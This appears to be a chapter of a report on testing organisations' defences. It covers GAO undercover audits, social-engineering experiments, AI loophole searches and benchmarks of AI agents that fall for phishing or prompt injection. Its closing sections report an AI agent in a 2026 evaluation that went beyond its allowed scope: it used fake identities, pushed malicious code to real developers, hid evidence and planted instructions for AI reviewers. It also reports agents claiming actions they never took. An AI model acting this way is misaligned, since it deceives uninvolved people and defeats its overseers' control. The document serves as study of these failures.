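AI can already do part of a threat-led test without deceiving anyone. Borrowing from CBEST's leg-up rule, the control group could give an AI agent an ordinary employee's access, on the assumption that someone will eventually fall for a phishing message, and see how far it gets. CISA's test suggests that this assumption is realistic. With that access, an agent might find the old password file or the overlooked connection to a partner, and human testers would have more time to call the help desk and question suppliers.

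The CBEST guide allows automated techniques, but certified individuals have to sign off all major activities. An AI agent would work best with a fixed list of systems to test, a time limit and a person who can stop it. The university study used similar controls, and its researchers saw no agent leave the permitted scope.

Faster testing would shorten only part of the process. The guide's indicative schedule allows 34 weeks for an assessment, including 24 for intelligence and testing. If AI did both in a single week, the assessment would still take 11 weeks, and repairs would take another six to 12 months. The total would fall from about 60–86 weeks to 37–63. To save more time, a firm would have to start repairs as soon as a finding comes in. CBEST already allows this for major weaknesses found during the intelligence phase, and testers can then simulate the repaired flaw so the rest of the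 test can go ahead.

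## Undercover tests of procedures, and AI searches of written rules

For years, government auditors have fooled officials by posing as ordinary members of the public. They ask for something they should not get and record what happens. The AI agents in the university penetration test did not have to fool anyone. An AI can also look for weaknesses by reading an institution's rules, which takes no deception but finds different faults.

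### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes GAO's latest undercover applications, in which it invented 20 people and sought subsidized health insurance for them through the federal marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the marketplace, is supposed to verify details such as each applicant's identity, citizenship and income.

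GAO applied for four of these people in October 2024, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. All four got fully subsidized insurance, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. For 2025, GAO sought coverage for all 20. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the last application when a broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one policy because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. In September 2025, subsidies for the other 18 still totaled over $10,000 a month.

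GAO warns that these results can't be generalized to real enrollees, but they do show how easily applications like these succeed. If the 19 completed attempts were independent, the true approval rate for such applications is probably above 85%.

In 2024, two of GAO's four applicants applied on the website, failed the online identity check as they should have, and got through after sending fictitious documents. The other two phoned insurance brokers. CMS had begun that month to require a verifiable Social Security number on brokers' applications, and the brokers' software flagged the invalid numbers. The brokers then rang the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway. One applicant received a notice that the marketplace had confirmed their income from documents, although GAO had sent none.

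GAO got similar results when it tested the marketplace for 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 it made eight recommendations. CMS carried out six of them, yet fictitious applicants still got through, partly because CMS could complete a recommendation without closing the gap. The number of completed recommendations is therefore a poor measure of repair. For example, GAO had asked for an assessment of fraud risks, and CMS produced one in 2018. In it, CMS rated the use of false documents as a low risk, even though it mentioned that GAO's testers had used them.

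In July 2024, CMS also stopped brokers from changing the insurance of people they were not already working with, unless the customer joined a three-way call with the call centre or made the change personally. CMS reported that plan changes involving a broker fell by nearly 70%. It suspended 850 agents and brokers on suspicion of fraud or abuse, but reinstated them all by May 2025, saying that this better followed its legal procedures. In August 2025, it ended a special enrolment period that let people state a low income and enrol before proving it.

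These repairs have not been enough. In *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), GAO found that brokers don't always have to use the three-way call, and that the call centre does little to confirm who is on the line. The number of complaints about unauthorized enrolments and plan switches confirmed by CMS more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, though some of that rise may come from people learning how to complain. Some state marketplaces have stronger controls, such as sending the customer a one-time passcode. The federal health department has accepted GAO's recommendation to strengthen its own controls.

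A repair can also hurt honest people. In 2026 the government removed about 760,000 enrollees from marketplace plans, saying they were ineligible for subsidies or did not exist (Law360, *Feds Cut 760K Enrollees From ACA Exchanges, Claim Fraud*). Some of them were real, and the government has reinstated some people (Appleby, 2026, *After booting 760K off ACA health plans, the Trump administration adds some people back*). If the government was wrong about only 1% of the 760,000, 7,600 people lost their insurance by mistake. Removing existing enrollees also doesn't by itself stop new fictitious applicants.

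### Guards at federal buildings

GAO has tested physical security in the same way. In tests it described to Congress in 2009, GAO investigators carried hidden bomb components past the guards at ten high-security federal buildings. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, responded by increasing inspections and revising training on X-ray machines and metal detectors. It also ran 53 similar tests, and in over half of them guards missed items such as guns and knives.

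In early 2024, GAO investigators tried to bring a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into federal buildings. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 71%. But guards also missed about half of the items in nearly 500 tests by the Federal Protective Service, where the margin of error is only about 4 points.

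The tests differ too much to show whether fifteen years of fixes achieved anything, since a bomb component hidden on someone's body is harder to find than a baton in a bag. The Service could have found out by repeating the same test every year.

The Service was already testing its guards often, but GAO had to recommend that it use the results to improve the guards' performance. By July 2024 the Service was analysing its data for common causes of failure. An organization that automates its tests could easily end up in the same position, with thousands of results and nobody responsible for acting on them.

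### How long a warning lasts

The simplest fix after a failed test is to warn the staff. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands measured how much a warning helps against visitors or callers. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys.

Bullée's doctoral thesis covers 162 employees who received such a visit. According to the University of Twente (2017), 59% of unwarned employees handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had learned beforehand how to recognize and respond to social engineering. These percentages fit 68 of 116 unwarned employees and 17 of 46 warned ones. With groups this small, the warning's true benefit could be from about 5 to 38 percentage points. Half of the visitors in the original experiment claimed some kind of authority,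 but the thesis found that neither this nor the employee's age or sex made a difference, according to an abstract on the website of Fraudehelpdesk, a Dutch fraud helpline.

The researchers also phoned employees and tried to persuade them to install software from an untrustworthy website. Among the 92 people in this experiment, 17% of those who had received a warning complied, compared with 40% of those who had not.

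*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, analyzed 48 of these calls to see how fast the warning wore off. Without a warning, 46% of employees complied, compared with 9% of those warned one week before the call and 55% of those warned two weeks before. The two warned groups seem to have had only 11 people each, so the difference between them is five people. The effect of the warning may fade more slowly than these figures suggest, but the effect of phishing exercises also seems to wear off within weeks.

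A warning is therefore worth sending when an employer knows an attack is under way. It is a weak permanent defence because it needs constant repetition, and more than a third of the warned employees still gave away their keys. Electronic door cards that the employer can cancel would limit the damage even if employees forget the warning.

### The Minnesota study

GAO's undercover work has the backing of Congress, but some outside researchers have run similar tests without permission. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested how maintainers review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They had no permission from anyone responsible for that review. They submitted what they called "hypocrite commits", changes that looked like small improvements but contained a deliberate flaw. In a paper the following February, they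 argued that such changes could get past reviewers.

Their evidence for this was thin. They had sent five changes from two accounts under false names, according to an LWN article reposted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to contain a flaw but turned out to be correct. The maintainers rejected the three flawed changes, though not always because of the flaw. Three rejections don't show that the review process is safe either, because the true acceptance rate for flawed changes could still be as high as 63%.

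The kernel developers were angry when they found out. In April 2021, after patches arrived from a separate Minnesota project, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting the university's contributions and to review all its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board demanded a full account of the study and the withdrawal of the paper, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* and Slashdot. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper.

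The board then checked the earlier work and found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches into kernel*. It also proposed working with researchers to write a guide to good practice, as LWN notes in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologized for the extra work that its "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

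Three flawed patches led developers to re-examine years of contributions, most of them made in good faith. The researchers could have avoided most of this by first asking a few project leaders for consent. Those leaders could have kept the test secret from the reviewers and blocked any flawed change that got through, much as a control group does in a CBEST assessment. Consent will matter more as AI makes such attempts easier. In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to another open-source project.

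### Searching tax law for loopholes

Using AI to search public rules almost entirely avoids the problem of consent. The most developed version of Schneier's proposal to search laws for loopholes before anyone exploits them is in US tax law. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) outlines a tool that congressional staff would run on a draft bill before the vote, and that judges and tax officials would run on draft opinions and rulings.

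Many tax strategies combine provisions that made sense separately. In 1997 Congress created the Roth IRA, a retirement account whose owner can withdraw the money tax-free. Taxpayers used these accounts to own a type of export company that Congress had given tax breaks more than two decades earlier, and an appeals court upheld the arrangement. Adding a sentence to the 1997 bill could have prevented it. In another case, the tax authority issued a ruling in 1974 that looked unfavourable to taxpayers, but the accounting firm PwC later built a strategy on it. The authority didn't revoke the ruling until 2006.

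Checking a new rule for loopholes takes much less work than searching all the old ones. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and cases, and each loophole combines two of them. A new rule adds 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing law contains about five billion. Similarly, adding a procedure to an office manual of 200 creates 200 new pairs, compared with 19,900 among the existing procedures.

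Three years later, the same researchers tested how well language models could do the work (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*). They collected 36 known tax strategies, mostly from an official list of abusive schemes. Each took a tax expert at least nine hours to write up and verify. For each one, the researchers gave two models the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked them to devise a strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would fully work, and 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

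Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. But the task was easier than a real search, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant passages from about 13 million words of tax code and regulations.

The models were worse at recognizing strategies that would fail. In another test, the researchers changed one step of each known strategy so that it could not work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20.

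When real loopholes are rare, error rates like these can produce far more false findings than real ones. In the same experiment, o3 accepted 35 of the 36 genuine strategies and a third of the broken ones. If a search produced 1,000 candidate strategies, of which 20 would work, o3 would approve about 19 real loopholes and 327 false ones at those rates. An expert would then have to reject about 17 false findings for each real one. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the broken strategies in the experiment differed from working ones by a single step, and many of the bad candidates in a real search would be easier to dismiss.

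Using a second AI to check the first would not have solved the problem in 2025. When o3, Gemini and Claude graded complete strategies, their grades had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the expert's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The expert gave one of o1-preview's strategies the top grade, and it appeared to be new, since the researchers could find no earlier trace of it. But by November 2025 they described it as "probably a loser in court", in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). A tax strategy can be arguable enough to avoid penalties and still lose if the authorities challenge it, so whether a finding counts as false depends partly on the standard the checker applies.

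Another approach makes checking easier by first translating the law into computer code. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try out actions the encoded rules allow, and unusually profitable sequences of actions point to possible avoidance schemes. The computer can confirm that a scheme works under the code, but not that the code matches the law. The translation also takes a lot of work, so the approach suits a short payment procedure better than a national tax system.

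### Loopholes in other regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, extended the search beyond tax. They took 32 real sets of rules that had later been amended to close loopholes, including drug patent law and an airline's contract with its passengers, and put the original versions into a simulation. Then they trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. They gave the model the rules and the scoring method but did not tell it to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, the system added a rule against it, and the model had to find another way to score well.

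On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The untrained model found 54% when it gave the same number of answers, so most of the ability came before the training.

The trained model's strategies matched a known loophole 91% of the time. The other 9% matched no known amendment, and each might be nonsense or a loophole that nobody has closed yet. Liu and colleagues count these strategies as errors when they calculate precision, but after removing near-duplicates, they report the unmatched share, 12.8%, as a rate of "novel true positives". They acknowledge that experts still have to check whether such strategies would work.

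The 61% figure may also be too high. All the loopholes were already public, so the model's training data may have included them. An AI judge decided whether a strategy matched an amendment, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. But one broad plan for the airline contract counted as a match for nine of the contract's ten amendments, which suggests a model can score well without identifying each fault separately.

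Many of the automatically written amendments in the experiment failed because they blocked the wording of an exploit but left the underlying gap open. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five sets of rules, the model kept finding loopholes to the end. When asked, it identified only 37% of its discoveries as exploitative.

### Checking a finding inside an organization

None of these studies searched a company's internal procedures, so they don't show how often an AI would be wrong about a help-desk script or a supplier contract. A company could find out by giving the AI old versions of procedures it has since corrected and counting how many of the corrected faults the AI finds. These documents are private, so the corrections are unlikely to be in the AI's training data.

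False findings should also be quicker to reject in a company than in tax law. If an AI reports that a caller could change a supplier's bank details without a second check, the finance manager can often say within minutes whether another step would stop the payment. At ten minutes each, a manager could review 100 findings in about 17 hours.

But the manager may be wrong about what the staff actually do, which is the main limit of reading rules. GAO's tests include examples of both kinds of weakness.

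| Weakness | Could a reader of the written rules find it? |
|---|---|
| Applicants could state a low income and enrol before proving it | Yes |
| New applications might not trigger the three-way call | Yes |
| The call centre helped brokers submit invalid Social Security numbers | No |
| The marketplace confirmed an income from documents that nobody had sent | No |
| Guards missed about half of the prohibited items | No |

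Someone reading the new rule in the third row would probably have praised it, since it required exactly the check that was missing before. Only a live test revealed that a phone call could get round it. But reading can cover every procedure an organization has, including those too dangerous to test, whereas GAO's investigators could follow only 20 applicants.

Records of past decisions can fill part of the gap without deceiving anyone. GAO searched the marketplace's enrolment data and found one Social Security number on more than 125 insurance policies in 2023. It also found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with changes the customers probably had not authorized. An AI could similarly compare a company's written rules with its call logs and payment records, and flag steps that staff often skip. Testers would then need live attempts only where the rules and records leave real doubt, such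 as at a help desk that does not log how it identified each caller.

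## Simulated employees, and tests of the AI agents that now do office work

A secret test of a help desk has to deceive the clerk who answers, and the testers can make only a few calls before the staff notice. To try to get around these limits, some researchers replace the clerk with a language model that plays an employee. Others test AI agents, which now read email, fill in forms and make payments for people, and so have become targets themselves.

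### Victims played by a language model

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues had one language model try to get sensitive information out of another. The attacking model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency on a professional networking site. The other model played a victim with a marked personality trait, such as high agreeableness or low conscientiousness. The researchers generated 1,350 conversations, 900 with a malicious aim and 450 without.

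Two people and a language model then graded each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partly successful or highly successful. A conversation could be graded partly successful if the attacker had won the victim's trust but not yet obtained the information. The graders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that readers can tell what happened in a conversation, but not that a real person would have answered as the simulated victim did.

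*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. Its simulator, PhishSim, counts a compromise only when the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat, such as entering login details on a malicious website. This measure is closer to the harm an organization wants to prevent, but a language model still generates the victim's actions.

In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 571 rounds of simulated voice phishing, or fraud by phone call. The evaluation, which included police experts, supported the realism of the procedure. Police officers know how these frauds unfold, so they can judge whether a simulated call takes a realistic course. They are less able to judge how often people give in, because many people who hang up never contact the police.

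Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, simulated the email of a company based on 149 employees of Enron, an American energy firm whose emails from 2000 to 2002 are public. At first the simulated employees gradually stopped writing to each other. The researchers kept the network going by having 10% of the accounts send real messages from the archive, and they used a statistical model of past activity to decide when the other employees would check their mail. The simulated traffic then came close to the real traffic in daily rhythm and in who wrote to whom.

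Next, the researchers let an attacker take over some of the accounts and send phishing emails to colleagues. An attack succeeded if the simulated recipient clicked a link or opened an attachment. The main measure was a detection score, which is roughly the chance that a recipient treats a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

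| Who the phishing email came from | Detection score |
|---|---|
| A random colleague | 0.81 |
| A colleague whose most frequent contact is the recipient | 0.73 |
| A teammate | 0.62 |
| The recipient's manager | 0.56 |
| A contact in another unit | 0.52 |
| The manager's manager | 0.46 |

The scores in the last four rows are each based on 100 phishing emails, so their margin of error is around 0.06. The order of the last three rows is therefore uncertain, but the simulated employees clearly did worse against senders they had reason to trust, even though they were instructed to watch for phishing.

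### Testing defences on simulated conversations

Simulated conversations can also be used to test AI that would warn a real person about a fraud in progress. The detector that Kumarage and colleagues built classified 81% of their simulated conversations correctly, compared with 68% for the best alternative they tried. However, they gave the detector information about the victim's personality. An employer would not normally have this information about its staff, and many employees would object to a system that collected it.

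*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models protect someone during a conversation. The researchers wrote 300 exchanges between a would-be tenant and a person offering a home, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. At up to five points in each exchange, each model chose whether to let it continue, ask for verification, warn the tenant or stop the conversation. The last three choices counted as interventions.

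| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened more often in honest conversations than in scams, so its warnings would have been no use to a tenant. Claude did far better, and whenever it intervened in a scam, it did so before the scammer asked for documents and money.

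Even Claude often misidentified the problem. In 60 of the scams, the contact had no control over the property on offer. Claude intervened in 51 of these, but its first intervention named the right problem in only 16. A tenant who checks the wrong thing may be reassured and pay. The same could happen in a finance office if a warning led a clerk to confirm that a supplier exists, when the new bank account was the fraudulent part.

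The scripts were fixed, so the fraudster never reacted to a warning, and no real tenant had to decide whether to believe the warnings. The study measures whether a model gives good advice. An employer would also need to know whether busy staff would follow it.

### Do simulated people fail as real ones do?

None of these studies compared a simulated failure rate with the behaviour of real employees. Miao and colleagues checked their email traffic against real traffic, but not their recipients' decisions against real clicks.

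Kumarage and colleagues argue that their simulation is realistic because it matches psychological research. Their highly conscientious simulated victims were especially vulnerable, and they cite studies in which conscientious people tend to follow rules and instructions. But they also cite studies that link *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing. Because they could cite published studies for either result, the simulation would have looked realistic either way.

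The simulated company can be roughly compared with the university experiment by Bethany and colleagues, in which about 21% of staff clicked on an AI-written request from their supervisor and 5% clicked on an AI-written email that the researchers classed as common phishing. The simulated employees were also easier to fool when the email came from a manager than when it came from a random colleague. Most security officers would have expected this without a simulation, and the detection scores are not an estimate of how many real employees would click.

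Running a simulation more often does not fix this. If real employees fail 10% of the time and simulated ones 2%, a million runs would only measure the 2% more precisely. For an office of 50 people who decide independently, the simulated rate would imply a 64% chance of at least one failure, when the real chance is over 99%. Simulated employees also tend to run on the same model, so a hundred of them with different personalities may all have the same blind spot.

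An employer could check a simulation against its own records. The San Diego hospital, for example, knows the failure rate for each of its ten lures. Researchers could show the same ten emails to simulated employees and compare the failure rates. If the simulation ranked the lures in the right order, it could help choose messages for a live test, but using it to estimate the organization's risk would be justified only if the rates also matched. The records should be unpublished, because published results may be in the model's training data.

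Without such a check, an employer has no good reason to use simulated failure rates to set a security budget, and even less reason to use them to decide which personality types need watching. Simulations are more reliable for testing procedures. If a simulated clerk follows the help-desk script exactly and still gives a stranger a password, the script is at fault. This holds even if the clerk doesn't resemble a real person, and the help-desk manager can confirm it by reading the script.

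### How often AI agents fall for deception

Testers can run an AI agent directly, so they don't need a simulated stand-in. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested AI models as inbox assistants that chose what to do with each email, such as reporting it, replying or clicking a link. Six models recognized every phishing email from old public collections and complied with none. This result is poor evidence of safety, because many of the emails were around twenty years old and the models may have seen them in training.

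The researchers then sent emails adapted to each model's weaknesses. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often failed to recognize these emails and often complied with them. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 also missed many but complied less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well, although Gemini missed a third of the emails in a later test that used a more general approach. The main test of that approach covered nine other models, four of which recognized fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

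Some of these rates seem to come from about a dozen emails per model, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark scores the action an agent chose or the reply it drafted, without carrying out the action or sending the reply.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a simulated environment of more than 30 applications, including payments, shopping and office software. An AI attacker posing as a trusted contact messages the agent over a long conversation. The attack succeeds only if the agent actually makes an unauthorized payment or leaks sensitive information. The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

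All 11 models failed some of the Chinese tasks. The attacker succeeded in 16.9% of these tasks against GPT-6, 18.1% against GPT-5.4, 35.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The average loss per task was ¥67 for GPT-6 and ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B, and the largest loss in a single conversation was over ¥40,000. Measuring losses as well as failures distinguishes an agent that loses ¥50 from one that loses ¥40,000.

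Results in one language did not reliably predict results in the other. GPT-5.4's failure rate was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. Across the main group of models, attacks set in a workplace succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

On average, the agents verified about one in seven of the attacker's claims that called for checking, and attacks succeeded much more often when they had no way to check. Some agents also reported actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such reports in the Chinese tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. An agent's own account may be wrong, so an employer has to judge the agent by the log of its actions.

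Agents that browse the web encounter deceptive pages as well as deceptive messages. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentBait, a set of tests that use such pages. The researchers gave 500 tasks, such as shopping, applying for jobs and completing surveys, to five open-source web agents running on GPT-4o. Each page included a deceptive request for something the user had not authorized or would not want, and the agents complied 67.5% of the time on average. Rates for individual agents ranged from 62.6% to 72.0%. The agents complied most often with requests to grant excessive permissions (80.9%) and least often with requests to disclose highly sensitive data such as card numbers (56.4%).

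When an attack failed, the agent had refused in only 72% of cases. In the others, it ran out of time, got stuck or made some other technical mistake. Attacks also succeeded somewhat less often on copies of 26 real websites, mainly because the pages were harder for the agents to use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer such mistakes, which could make them easier to exploit unless their judgement has also improved.

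### What reduced the failures

An agent's standing instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. A company therefore learns very little about its risk if it tests a model with one set of instructions and deploys it with another.

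Making models more cautious also makes them block more legitimate emails. One change to the instructions raised the share blocked by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. Litvak's most accurate instructions told models to look for particular warning signs. Models given these instructions caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones, but they missed far more phishing emails when attackers left those signs out.

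The other two benchmarks that tested defences also measured their effect on honest work.

| Defence | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check on each action of a web agent (Wu and colleagues) | 67.5% | About 15% | Completed tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0% |
| Safety instructions for GPT-5.4 (He and colleagues) | 18.1% | 0.6% | Refusals rose from 45% to 55% |
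| Extra training for Qwen3-8B (He and colleagues) | 84.3% | 38.8% | Completed requests fell from 100% to 87.5% |

The separate check compares each action an agent is about to take with the user's request and with known facts, and blocks the action if they conflict. It had the smallest drawback, though it also made the agents 7.7% slower. Written warnings in the agents' instructions did much less to stop the attacks. The researchers tested the check against attacks of their own design and left testing against attackers who adapt to it for later work.

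With safety instructions, GPT-5.4 almost never fell for ordinary deception in the Chinese tasks, but even without them it refused nearly half of all honest requests. Suppose an agent with these error rates handles 10,000 payment requests, ten of them fraudulent. With the safety instructions, it would stop about two more frauds and refuse about 1,000 more honest requests. The company could have the agent pass doubtful requests to a person instead of refusing them. At two minutes each, the extra 1,000 would take about 33 hours of staff time, which might be worthwhile for large payments but not for small ones.

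Even with safety instructions, GPT-5.4 fell for 45% of attacks when the attacker's messages also contained commands aimed at the AI, a technique called prompt injection. With the weaker model GLM-5, the instructions cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 61.8% to 36.9% but increased false reports of action from 187 to 221.

Training that rewarded Qwen3-8B for checking claims and penalized it for dangerous actions gave it a more useful kind of caution. Before training, it carried out every honest request but checked first in at most 12.5% of cases. Afterwards, it checked and then completed 77.5% of honest requests and refused only 5%. A fraud rate of 38.8% is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account, so a company would also need to limit what the agent can pay without approval.

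### Why tests of agents carry over better than simulated people

A company can copy its own AI agent, with the same model, instructions and tools, and attack the copy in a simulated office. This tests the system the company uses, whereas a simulated human clerk is only a guess at how a real one behaves. The copy can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so repeated attacks don't make it more cautious.

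The company can therefore make enough attempts to measure small risks. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably no higher than about 0.1%.

Repairs are also easier to check. The company can change the agent's instructions, repeat the same attacks and test whether the agent still handles a set of honest requests as well as before. The repair applies to every copy of the agent and lasts until someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. The company then has to run the tests again. A warning to human staff, by contrast, seems to wear off within weeks.

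The tests still cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. The six models that handled every old phishing email perfectly would have passed thousands of similar tests, but four of them often failed against new emails. Copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so an attacker's message that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, and there may be no colleague who becomes suspicious and reports it.

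Designing good attacks still took human skill. He and colleagues asked three language models to write test scenarios, given only the setting and difficulty level. The best set fooled Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for scenarios that people designed with advice from fraud specialists. A company that relied on the AI-written scenarios would have thought its agent much safer than it was. The human scenarios took about an hour each to design, so a company could write a few dozen for its riskiest procedures and let AI conduct the conversations.

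Tests of agents are a poor guide to how the people who work beside them will behave. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every phishing email in a small set that relied on authority and urgency, but employees in the university experiment named urgency as one of their main reasons for complying. This is also a reason to doubt simulated employees, because a language model playing a clerk may detect pressure that would make a real clerk give in.

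## Incidents in which people and procedures were attacked

In July 2026, an AI agent undergoing a test tried to persuade a volunteer programmer to approve malicious code. The programmer had no connection to the test, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was the clearest case up to then of an AI agent attacking an approval step on its own initiative. Human criminals have attacked the same kinds of approval step for years, so their cases help show which tests might have found the weaknesses in time.

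### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the 122 runs the models took a total of 19 actions outside the test, on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

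Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited organizations, took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and decided to reach the machine by planting malware in a public project there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of what followed. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent posed as a human, submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers.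 The agent responded by inventing a second person to vouch for the change.

The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also claimed the malicious content was an accident and rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence. It was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. They never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

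XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes Anthropic's examination of eight other runs. In five of them, Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions for an AI that it expected to review its code. One agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts on GitHub, which later agents found and used.

### How the test conditions contributed

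AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public does not get models in that configuration.

The instructions for some tasks also mistakenly put the intended route off limits, so an agent that obeyed them had almost no way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this error. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because it assumed that models trained to behave well did not need to be told.

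Two researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagree about how to describe this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the agents did what people had asked, which was to hack, and that saying they "went rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more struck by how often agents from several developers have used unauthorized methods when those looked useful. Mitchell is right that the agent was pursuing an aim AISI had given it, but AISI had not approved its methods, and a forged endorsement puts a maintainer in the same position whatever the sender's ultimate purpose.

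### What stopped the attack

A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public tested it safely and raised the alarm. AISI credits ordinary good practice, but adds that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance. That seems fair, since even if reviewers caught 95% of such submissions, an agent that tried 20 projects with independent reviewers would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. The Mythos 5 agent concentrated on a single project, but a future agent might try several.

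AISI's own supervision worked less well. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI then shut everything down within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch this evaluation as it ran.

Other laboratories had similar incidents that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's NCSC, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but a common failure, a lack of monitoring.

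Testers could have examined the two organizations in different ways. The software project could have agreed to undercover trials of its review process, like the one the Minnesota researchers ran without consent. A series of these trials would have shown how reliable its reviewers were.

At AISI, a staff member could have played a misbehaving agent during an evaluation and timed how long it took anyone to notice. Someone could have found the faulty instructions without an attack, by comparing them with a plan of the network or checking that the task had a permitted solution. AISI has since decided to add such checks, along with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

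### Did the model know its targets were real?

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this question. Both replayed parts of the incident in simulations, so no real person received anything.

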